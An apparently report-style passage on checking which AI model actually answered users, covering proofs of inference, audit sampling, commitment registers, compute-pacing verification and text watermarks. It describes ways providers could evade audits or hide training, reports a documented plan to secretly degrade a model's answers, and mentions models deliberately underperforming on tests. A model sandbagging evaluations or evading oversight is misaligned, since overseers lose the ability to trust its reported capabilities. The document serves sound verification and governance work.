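A safety test describes only the model that answered the tester's questions. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests in March, and it refuses 980 of them. In April the developer retrains the model to stop it refusing harmless questions, and the new version refuses only 900 of the same requests. The audit report still gives a refusal rate of 98%, but the public is now using a model that answers five times as many of them.

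With FlashProve, the auditor could record the commitment to the tested weights and later demand proofs that live replies come from them. This would expose the retrained model. It would help less if the developer had left the weights alone but loosened a safety filter.

In two well-known cases from 2025, the company had announced that a different model was involved, but the announcement was easy to miss.

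### The Maverick on the leaderboard

LMArena is a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the votes determine the models' rankings. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the model on which Anthropic later tested FlashProve. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison noted that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added a correction that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. In its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta had attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

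In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also promised to release more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and change its rules. In those results, the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then scored the public version, which by 11 April ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025) reports. AI News describes these three as older rivals.

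Had FlashProve existed, LMArena could have asked Meta to submit a commitment to its model's weights with its entry, and proofs for some of the replies people voted on. After the launch, it could have asked Meta to show that the released weights matched that commitment. Meta could not have done so, because the released weights were different from those of the model it entered.

### ChatGPT's safety router

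On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". A reasoning model works through a problem before answering.

Later that month, users of the older GPT-4o model complained about its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI had begun testing the router. He said it switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic, a much broader category than acute distress.

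OpenAI said it made the switch because reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently, so the switch may well have helped the people concerned, but it still creates a problem for auditors. An auditor who tests GPT-4o directly with messages about self-harm learns little about what ChatGPT users who picked GPT-4o will see, because another model may answer them. If the auditor tests through ChatGPT instead, they may attribute another model's answers to GPT-4o.

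The default model changed too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, says that an update on 3 October reduced undesirable responses in such conversations by 65–80%. After that update, an auditor's results from September would have overstated how often the model gave such responses.

Professional testers had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, explains that Anthropic screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Through the API, testers got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions at 93% with Opus's answers included and 56% with refusals counted as failures. Each score reflects what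 some customers get, but neither measures the Fable 5 weights alone.

### From test day to live service

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how proofs could connect a test to later use. A developer proves that its model produced the test answers and publishes the results with a hash of the weights. Anyone who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. South and colleagues also suggested making challenges at random and, as FlashProve does, returning answers first and proving them later.

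They demonstrated the method on small models, including a handwritten-digit recogniser and a GPT-2-style language model. FlashProve makes the method plausible for much larger models. If each question and answer fitted in the 1,024-token window, proving a test of 1,000 questions on Maverick would take about 2.6 hours on one H100.

An audit using FlashProve could go like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment before the test begins.
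2. The auditor sends the test questions, keeps the replies, and then chooses some of them for the provider to prove.
3. The auditor names the commitment in the published report.
4. After the release, the auditor keeps choosing live replies at random and demanding proofs against the same commitment.

Step 2 needs proofs because without them a provider could commit to a cheap model, answer the test with one that gives more careful replies, and serve the cheap one to the public. Every live reply would have a valid proof, but the report would describe a model that no customer had used. The sampling formula gives the number of live replies to check, such as 299 to look for substitution in 1% of replies.

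The auditor must also decide how much of the test to publish. Releasing every answer with its proof lets outsiders look for problems the auditor missed. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose good overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. But published answers can help a rival train a copy of the model. As an alternative, South and colleagues describe adding a proof that reveals only the final score, which takes more computation and requires someone to audit the scoring code. Proving the score is harder for a safety test, because a person or another model usually has to judge whether each reply was harmful.

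With FlashProve, the provider sees the test questions and could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind has tried a way to avoid this, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside an enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. Customers use the model outside the enclave, so an auditor would still need a way to link the tested model to the one being served. Software inside the enclave could compute a commitment for this purpose.

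### Samples from ordinary users

In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI provider could similarly recognise auditors by their account, payment card or questions, since few customers ask repeatedly about nerve agents. If it served the tested model only to auditors, every proof they requested would be valid even though other customers were getting a different model.

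The auditor therefore needs replies that went to ordinary users. One way to get them is to open ordinary accounts and ask ordinary questions. This exposes nobody's private conversations, but to learn what replies distressed users get, the auditor would have to imitate such users convincingly.

The auditor could also ask real users for replies they have already received. Because FlashProve makes its proofs after a reply is generated, a volunteer could hand over last week's conversation, which the provider could not have known would be checked. A volunteer might alter a reply to get the provider into trouble, so the provider should sign each reply when sending it, so the auditor can check that it hasn't been changed.

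Volunteers are unlikely to be typical customers. If a provider switches only its free users to a cheaper model, and only in the evening, a sample of daytime business users will miss it. Auditors would get better coverage by sampling from the provider's full traffic records, but most of those users have not agreed to let anyone read their conversations.

The auditor would have to see every conversation it checked, and a random sample of a few hundred would probably include some about illness, debt or divorce. The provider can't black out the names first, because changing a word changes the input and the proof would no longer match it. In a case like ChatGPT's router, the conversations most worth checking are also among the most private.

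South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, argues that technical tools can reconcile privacy and auditability when they conflict. For example, the checking program could run in an enclave and report only how many proofs it accepted. Alternatively, a further proof could show that 299 hidden conversations all have valid proofs. In either case, the system would also have to check that each conversation belongs to the day's published hash tree, because an auditor who sees only the number 299 can't tell whether the provider made the conversations up.

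These methods would take longer to build than a panel of paid volunteers who agree to share some of their chats, so a panel seems the better place to start. The auditor could use its own accounts to cover topics that volunteers won't share.

### Changes the commitment catches and misses

Changing a single weight changes the commitment. If a developer retrains its model to fix a spelling habit, proofs against the old commitment will fail even though the model is no more dangerous. Proofs will also fail if a host switches from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, although that switch barely changed the model's scores in Solberg's tests.

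The commitment also doesn't show how much the model has changed, because a small edit changes the fingerprint as much as replacing the model would. Someone has to decide whether the old test results still apply. A short repeat of the safety test might be enough after a small change, but a new training run should require a full repeat. A provider's assurance that a change was small shouldn't exempt the model from the short test, because even brief retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

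The provider has to replace each commitment when it reaches its limit on requests, so a new commitment doesn't always mean new weights. The old and new commitments will look unrelated, but in principle the provider could prove that both contain the same weights.

The opposite problem, where behaviour changes but the weights do not, is more serious for safety. *The name is not the model*, a paper posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a June 2026 experiment. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, both directly through Google and through the routing service OpenRouter. A panel of 11 AI models judged that Gemini gave harmful help on 57% of requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. Over 12 days, the share of requests accepted through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19%, although OpenRouter reported the same dated version of the model throughout.

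The experiment covered one model and 100 requests, so it can't show how common such differences are. Its author couldn't tell whether the weights differed, and thought a hidden prompt or policy was a more likely explanation. If replies from both routes had come with proofs against the same commitment, the author could have ruled out a difference in weights and looked at the hidden instructions, which a verifier sees as part of the input.

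What a proof reveals depends on which part of the service has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 said the company would secretly weaken the model's answers if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the three methods listed in the documentation: changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of weights, and using steering vectors, which shift the model's intermediate results. After public criticism, Anthropic began sending those requests to Opus 4.8 instead and telling the user.

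The table shows what an auditor would find after these and other changes. Its entries apply when the provider serves the integer model with greedy decoding, each proof covers the whole reply, and the change altered the reply.

| Change to the service | New commitment needed? | Result when the auditor checks a live reply against the old commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new number format | Yes | No valid proof |
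| New system prompt | No | Valid proof, with the new prompt visible in the input |
| Steering vector | No | No valid proof, because the calculation broke the model's rules |
| Extra fine-tuned weights for some requests | Yes, for the altered version | No valid proof |
| Router that picks another model | No | No valid proof, though the other model's commitment would fit |
| Filter that replaces the reply | No | No valid proof of the text the user saw |
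| Filter removed or loosened | No | Valid proof, and no sign of the change |

The last row is the most worrying. If an auditor tests a model behind a strict filter and the provider later removes the filter, the model's dangerous replies reach the public with valid proofs. The auditor would have to repeat some of the dangerous requests from an ordinary account to notice the change.

Forethought wants companies to promise not to use hidden interventions like the one Anthropic planned, and to publish "system specs" that describe how the whole service should behave. A safety report likewise needs to describe the whole service that the auditor tested, because the commitment can identify only the weights.

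### A register of commitments

A commitment is only a number, so someone has to record which product it belongs to and when. Here is a possible entry for an imaginary chatbot called Heron.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product name | Heron 3 |
| Commitment | 7f3a…, published 2 March |
| In public use | 9 March to 20 April |
| Number format | 4-bit weights, integer rules version 1.2 |
| System prompt | Hash of the text, with a full copy held by the auditor |
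| Safety filter | Version 14, with a hash of its files |
| Choice of tokens | Highest-scoring token |
| Other models that may answer | Heron Care, for messages about self-harm |
| Reason for the new entry | Retrained to reduce unnecessary refusals |
| Safety tests | Full audit, 5 March |
| Confirmed by | An auditor who watched the provider compute the commitment |

The dates prevent a provider from keeping last year's well-tested weights and using them to prove replies that an untested model wrote this week. A proof should count only if the commitment was in use when the user received the reply. Providers usually move their servers to a new version gradually, so two entries might overlap for a few days.

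Too many overlapping entries would make the register useless. If a provider lists ten models under one name, a valid proof shows only that one of the ten produced the reply. The line for other models has the same weakness, because a provider could claim that its safety router had picked the cheaper model every time. The provider should therefore state how often it expects the router to switch. If Heron's maker expects 2% and the auditor finds 30% in its sample, the maker would need to explain the difference. A stronger check would be for the provider to commit to the router's weights and prove the router's decisions.

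The entries for the system prompt and filter need separate checks. A hash can show that the auditor's copy of the filter matches the one in the register, but not that the live service uses it. The auditor can compare the registered system prompt with the input in each sampled proof.

Whoever runs the register should let providers add entries but never edit old ones. Web browsers already rely on public logs like this to catch certificates issued without the website owner's knowledge. A register for AI models would have had one entry for ChatGPT's default model before 3 October 2025 and another after, and a reader could have seen which one a safety test covered. LMArena could have printed a commitment beside each score.

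### Who could confirm an entry

For a model with secret weights, someone inside the company must confirm that the commitment in the register came from the weights sold as Heron 3. Until recently, few outsiders could have done this. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* that companies usually let outside testers try a finished model shortly before its release. Evaluators are now asking for versions saved during training and for the companies' own test logs.

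Evaluators are starting to get more access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would let evaluators work inside their companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. An evaluator with this access could watch an engineer compute the commitment and check that the same weights go to the public servers.

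The terms are still in dispute. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. They should be more willing to publish a commitment than most findings, because it reveals nothing about the weights, though a company might still object to publishing its model's architecture.

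Government testers' access to models also depends on politics. The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested models before their release. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. If the British testers get a model weeks after the Americans, they can't be sure that it is the same version. The two governments could check this without sharing the model or their results if each test produced a commitment to the model's weights and proofs that the tested replies came from those weights.

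## Could a regulator use proofs to enforce limits on which models run?

A regulator could use proofs to check that customers' replies come from approved models, if the provider cooperates and the conversations are short. Proofs are much weaker evidence about whether a company is training new models. The closest thing to an approved-model rule so far is an American arrangement that began in June 2026.

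### The US framework and the June order

That month President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

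The action against Anthropic was a directive to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the directive alarmed European and Canadian leaders, who worried that an American decision could cut off their countries' projects without warning.

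Commentators had already disagreed about the executive order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made the framework mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

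Government testers could use proofs to fill one gap in the framework, by checking after a model's release that customers were getting the weights they had tested. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Even with proofs, the public can't tell whether a model was approved unless someone publishes the list of approved models.

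Proofs would have helped less with the June directive, because they show which weights produced a reply, not whether the customer was in Toronto or Texas. They could have helped if the government suspected a provider of still serving a withdrawn model under another name, since those replies would have no valid proof under an approved commitment.

### What an approved list would need

The regulator could sample live replies as an auditor would, but check each one against a list of approved commitments instead of a single commitment. It would not need to know which approved model answered, so a provider with ten approved models could switch between them freely. In principle, a proof could also hide which of the ten answered, although FlashProve doesn't offer this.

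The 1,024-token window leaves a large loophole. A provider can't prove which model produced the output in a longer conversation, so the regulator would have to exempt long conversations or ban them. If it exempted them, a provider could use an unapproved model for long conversations and still pass every check. Most work by AI agents falls into this category, and a more capable model is especially valuable for that work.

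A rule that covers only replies to customers would also miss models used internally, such as the research model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that an agreement between countries might require approval even for models that a company uses only internally. Companies would also commit to every version saved during training. With FlashProve, preparing each commitment takes about 39 minutes for a model the size of Maverick, which is manageable for a few dozen versions but a burden for thousands.

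The same paper describes a hypothetical list of banned uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Its author thinks the hardest violation to detect would be secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose. A FlashProve proof would still be valid in that case, so someone would have to read the conversation and judge its purpose.

Published weights are harder to control. A regulator could require proofs from a company that hosts Llama 4 Maverick, but not easily from someone who runs a downloaded copy privately. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Licensing weights could also raise free-speech questions in the United States. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating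 AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

### Proof that a search found nothing

Before approving a model, a regulator may want evidence that it can't do something dangerous. To provide this, a developer could adapt Anthropic's idea of proving that a model examined a software patch for a million tokens without finding a flaw. For example, the developer could prove that its model had repeatedly tried and failed to break into a test network.

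The proofs would be affordable. A million tokens would fill 977 windows, which one H100 could prove in batches in about two and a half hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost less than $8. The proof files would take up about 18 GB.

How much the result means depends on each attempt's chance of finding a flaw and on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose the patch has a flaw that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, there is a 38% chance that all 977 miss it. If the chance were 1 in 100, the model would almost certainly find the flaw. But attempts by one model are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a piece of code once will probably misunderstand it again. Under greedy decoding, repeating an identical prompt adds nothing because the reply will be the same. The short window also makes it easy to miss flaws that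 involve several distant parts of a program.

A dishonest provider could also leave out any attempts that found the flaw. Publishing a hash of the prompts in advance would not prevent this, because the provider could already have tried them in private. It would be better for the customer or regulator to choose the prompts after the provider has committed to the weights and the patch. With greedy decoding, each prompt has only one possible reply, and the provider must prove every reply.

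Someone still has to check the replies for reported flaws. The developer might also have trained the model to overlook flaws. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development, warns that companies might make models deliberately underperform in tests of AI research ability.

A regulator could guard against a weak search by planting known flaws in similar patches. A million-token search that finds no flaw in the real patch is fairly reassuring if the model found 18 of 20 planted flaws, but offers little reassurance if it found only two. This check is less reliable if the model can recognise which patches are tests.

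### Showing that chips are busy

Anthropic also says proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Pacing means controlling when companies develop AI above a given capability level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build it, and proposes principles for legislation. AI Futures Project reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing.

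One AI Futures Project proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power on inference for outside customers. For a temporary pause, the minimum would be 100%, and any chips not serving customers would stand idle. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models but would have less computing power for building new ones.

Using proofs to enforce limits on which models run would be a big change. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

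A company could offer proofs of its inference as evidence that it was meeting the minimum. But as 智东西 points out, these would show only that the inference took place, and the company could be training other models at the same time. For example, processing the prompts for 10 million short requests a day would occupy only about 15 of a company's 10,000 H100s, so even if the company proved every reply, the regulator would learn nothing about the other 9,985.

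A company with enough requests to fill its chips could also understate how fast they work. In Anthropic's comparison, the ordinary server was about 30% faster under the heaviest load. A company with 1,000 chips could report the slower speed, do all the work on about 770 and use the other 230 for training. Storing and reusing intermediate results could free many more chips.

A proof doesn't show which chip did the work, so the inference could have run on rented chips in another country while the declared chips were training a model.

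Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference to attempt many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. An approved list would detect some of this, because each adjustment changes the weights so that they no longer match the approved commitment, but it would not detect a company using an approved model to write training material for a new one. AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to agree not to train on customers' conversations or buy AI-generated data from outside.

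### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A regulator would need to know what every chip was doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its work, including the chip-hours used and details such as the model, the user and the code. The company would then sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a slowdown reduces the share of computing power used for research to improve capabilities from about two-thirds to 20%, and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

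Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. AI Futures Project suggests strict limits that reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. If the 6% error is also a share of all computing power, it could let a company do more than twice the permitted amount of capabilities work.

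Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic wants the outside evaluators it is letting into the company to monitor such figures. These evaluators could investigate much of what proofs of inference don't cover by examining training code and interviewing staff.

Insiders may not be acceptable or sufficient for checks between rival countries. The table lists four ways to hide training from a check based only on proofs, and what might expose each one.

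| How a company could hide training | What might expose it |
|---|---|
| Using chips it has not declared | Records of chip sales, and inspections |
| Labelling training as inference | Recordings of network traffic, and recomputation of random samples |
| Keeping a partly trained model in memory during inspections | Filling the memory with other data |
| Training a new model on an approved model's replies | Training logs, code audits and interviews |

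The MIRI paper describes how the recordings might work. Inspectors would attach simple devices to the network cables of a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred for inference. The devices would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the other country, while the company kept the full record. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the company would load the matching records into a sealed set of computers at its own site. Those computers would repeat the work and report whether the results matched. If a record was missing or did not match its hash, the company would fail the check.

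A company might try to get around the devices by sending signals through power lines or radio. According to the paper, holding such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying out weights the size of Maverick's would take about 59 years, but a short message could still get out.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers how to slow training by restricting communication between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running inference, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. According to the post, training "would hardly slow at all" without three further measures: checks on what is in a chip's memory, frequent memory wipes and accurate recomputation of outputs.

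To wipe the memory, inspectors would fill it with random data and then ask for random pieces back, which would show that nothing else was stored there. The MIRI paper estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. Frequent wipes would therefore interrupt service to customers.

In the forum post, the author first wrote that none of the three measures was obviously feasible at short notice. In a later edit, the author judged them feasible and expected people to build prototypes of some within months. The author was less confident that any of this would work if powerful AI was already inventing new training methods quickly.

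A proof of training would address the gap more directly. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that want to use zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation a training run used. Such a proof would still cover only the runs a company declared. In a comment on the forum version of the MIRI paper, its author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

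### Proofs between rival countries

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement that they can't check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make this point in an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, and argue that investing in verification now could make more agreements possible later. Whatever the rules are, much of the problem is establishing which models, data and code are running on the other side's chips.

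The best argument for proofs like FlashProve's is that neither side has to trust the other's chips. An American inspector could check a Chinese company's proof on a processor made in the United States. If the Chinese company's chips had been sabotaged, they might fail to produce a proof or leak the company's secrets, but they could not make a false proof pass a sound checker.

Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, requires both sides to trust the chip's maker. The MIRI paper explains why rivals find such trust so difficult. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering its visible layout, and that the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics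 both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The paper's preferred system has each side and a third party repeat the sampled work on separate computers, so it doesn't depend on shared trust. Its backup plan is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove the need for the sealed computers and for equipment from the other country to handle a company's secrets.

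FlashProve does not yet keep conversations private, because whoever checks a proof sees the prompt and the reply. American and Chinese companies could hardly send their customers' conversations to each other's governments. A future version could hide the text and prove only that it matches the hashes recorded from the network. It would also have to hide the model's architecture. The MIRI paper cites a method that does this, but only for convolutional networks, a type of model common in image recognition.

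False alarms would be another problem, because honest replies from a floating-point server sometimes fail FlashProve's check. The MIRI paper warns that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. But if both sides routinely excused failed checks, a real violation could pass as a technical fault. The countries would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check, or require companies to serve the integer model.

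### How much of an agreement could depend on proofs

The overhead of 72 to 94 times is a weaker objection than it seems, because inspectors would need to check only a sample of replies. The MIRI paper's target is for verification to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For requests that fit FlashProve's window, about 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of detecting violations that occur in 0.1% of replies, and would use about 0.003% of the daily capacity of 10,000 H100s.

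A more serious objection is that proofs of inference can't find undeclared chips or show that a company isn't training a model. An agreement would still need inspectors, network devices and a complete account of the hardware. Once those were in place, recomputation could also confirm which model produced a sampled reply, and it could cover long conversations. FlashProve would then be useful mainly where one side refused to let the other's computers handle its data.

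In a domestic slowdown, proofs would fit best in the part of Dean and Larsen's log that covers customers. An auditor could pick entries at random and ask the company to prove that the named model produced the recorded replies. But the log would omit transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. FlashProve works from a stored record, so the company could not prove those replies later, and the auditor would have to check that share of the work another way.

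## How does it compare with watermarks and signed content records?

Someone who finds a dangerous passage on a website usually has none of the records that a proof of inference needs, and may not know which company to ask. Watermarks and signed content records can help here because they come with the content. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector can find later. A signed content record is a note attached to a file to identify its source. Large AI companies already use both, partly because of new laws, whereas no company has announced plans to deploy FlashProve.

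### How a text watermark works

Most sentences can continue in more than one good way. For example, a model might give similar scores to "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and" (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). A watermark uses a secret key, in effect a long random number, to influence such choices.

The simplest kind is the green-list method, which Stellman illustrates with a small interactive demonstration in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). Before the model picks each token, the provider's software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The division changes with each previous token, so a reader sees no pattern. A detector with the key can recreate every division and count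 the green tokens.

About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green by chance. In a text of 200 tokens, that is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, the excess of 30 is about 4.2 standard deviations (a z-score of 4.2). Only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts of this length would contain 130 or more green tokens.

Short texts contain much weaker evidence. The table shows how the evidence changes with length when 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example.

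| Tokens in the text | Green tokens | z-score | Chance of at least as many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 4% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The number of extra green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. The Pillbox reply, "Take 1 gram of paracetamol every two hours", has about ten tokens. A watermarked version would typically contain six or seven green ones, which could easily occur by chance.

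Predictable text is also hard to mark. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the key has no choice to influence. If a text is so predictable that the mark raises the share of green tokens to only 55%, the detector needs 1,600 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, compared with about 180 tokens at 65%.

### The methods in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

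Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). The method changes how the software chooses between tokens, without changing the model's scores. The software draws several candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a number. It chooses between the candidates in a knockout tournament, where the higher number wins each match. The detector recalculates the numbers for the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is unusually high.

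In one of its settings, the SynthID-Text watermark does not change the probability of any single reply. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version on two open-weight models. For prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new random seed. For code, one model gave correct answers three percentage points less often, and the other showed no measurable loss. The detector did little better than chance on the code.

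OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a combination of the green-list method and an earlier technique that preserves the model's probabilities. A watermark with a fixed key tends to make repeated answers to the same question more alike. textGrain limits this by capping how much of the model's randomness the watermark can use, but the cap also makes it harder to detect.

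### What a detected mark identifies

No mark in current use is known to identify an exact model version. Claude's mark comes closest to naming a product. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched since 2 August 2026 have carried it from the start, and Anthropic has since added it to earlier models, including Claude Opus 3. In six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The mark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

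Anthropic says that someone with the key can answer only the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" The answer would not show whether the text came from the newest Claude or a model released years earlier.

OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October 2026. It planned to add the watermark over the following weeks to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the user's identity or the prompt (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

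Two days later, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) describes it as a way to check whether content came from Google's AI or its industry partners' tools. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, it checks photos, video and audio but not text, and detects marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao.

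| Signal | Who can check it | What a positive result identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text watermark | Approved organisations and some business customers | Claude, but not the version |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Approved researchers and expert organisations | OpenAI, but not the model |
| SynthID in images, video and audio | Anyone | AI tools from Google or a partner |
| Claude's signed file record | Anyone | Claude, as maker or editor of the file |
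| OpenAI's signed file record | Anyone | OpenAI as the signer, plus any details in the record |

A provider could make its watermark identify the model version by using a different key for each one. The detector would then try every key. Anthropic lists 19 models that carry its text mark. If each key had an independent 1% chance of a false match, an unmarked text would match at least one of the 19 about 17% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the provider would have to cut each key's chance of a false match to about 0.05%, and the detector would need longer texts.

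Even then, a match would identify the key, not the weights. The software adds the mark when it chooses each token, so text from a retrained model, or one altered by an intruder, would carry the same mark. A dishonest provider could run a cheap model with the expensive model's key. FlashProve would expose any of these changes that altered the reply.

GaussMark, a research method, puts the mark in a model's weights by adding a little secret noise to some of them. This links the mark more closely to the model, but the detector needs a copy of the model, which a company that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to give an investigator.

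### False alarms

A watermark detector needs a cut-off, which companies often describe by its false-positive rate, the share of unmarked text that the detector flags by mistake. Rijo reports that at a target rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

A 1% false positive rate can cause serious problems when most texts are unmarked. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 posts of 200 tokens each, and a marked model wrote 100 of them. The detector finds 80 of those but also flags 99 of the other 9,900, so fewer than half of the flagged posts came from the model.

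The true error rate may also be higher than the target. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several watermarks with 1,000 random keys each, usually on 10,000 unmarked passages from each dataset. Many methods guarantee a 1% error rate only as an average over all possible keys, but a company normally picks one key and uses it on everything. If one key in ten wrongly flagged 10% of human writing and the rest never made a mistake, the average would still be 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would have a 10% error rate.

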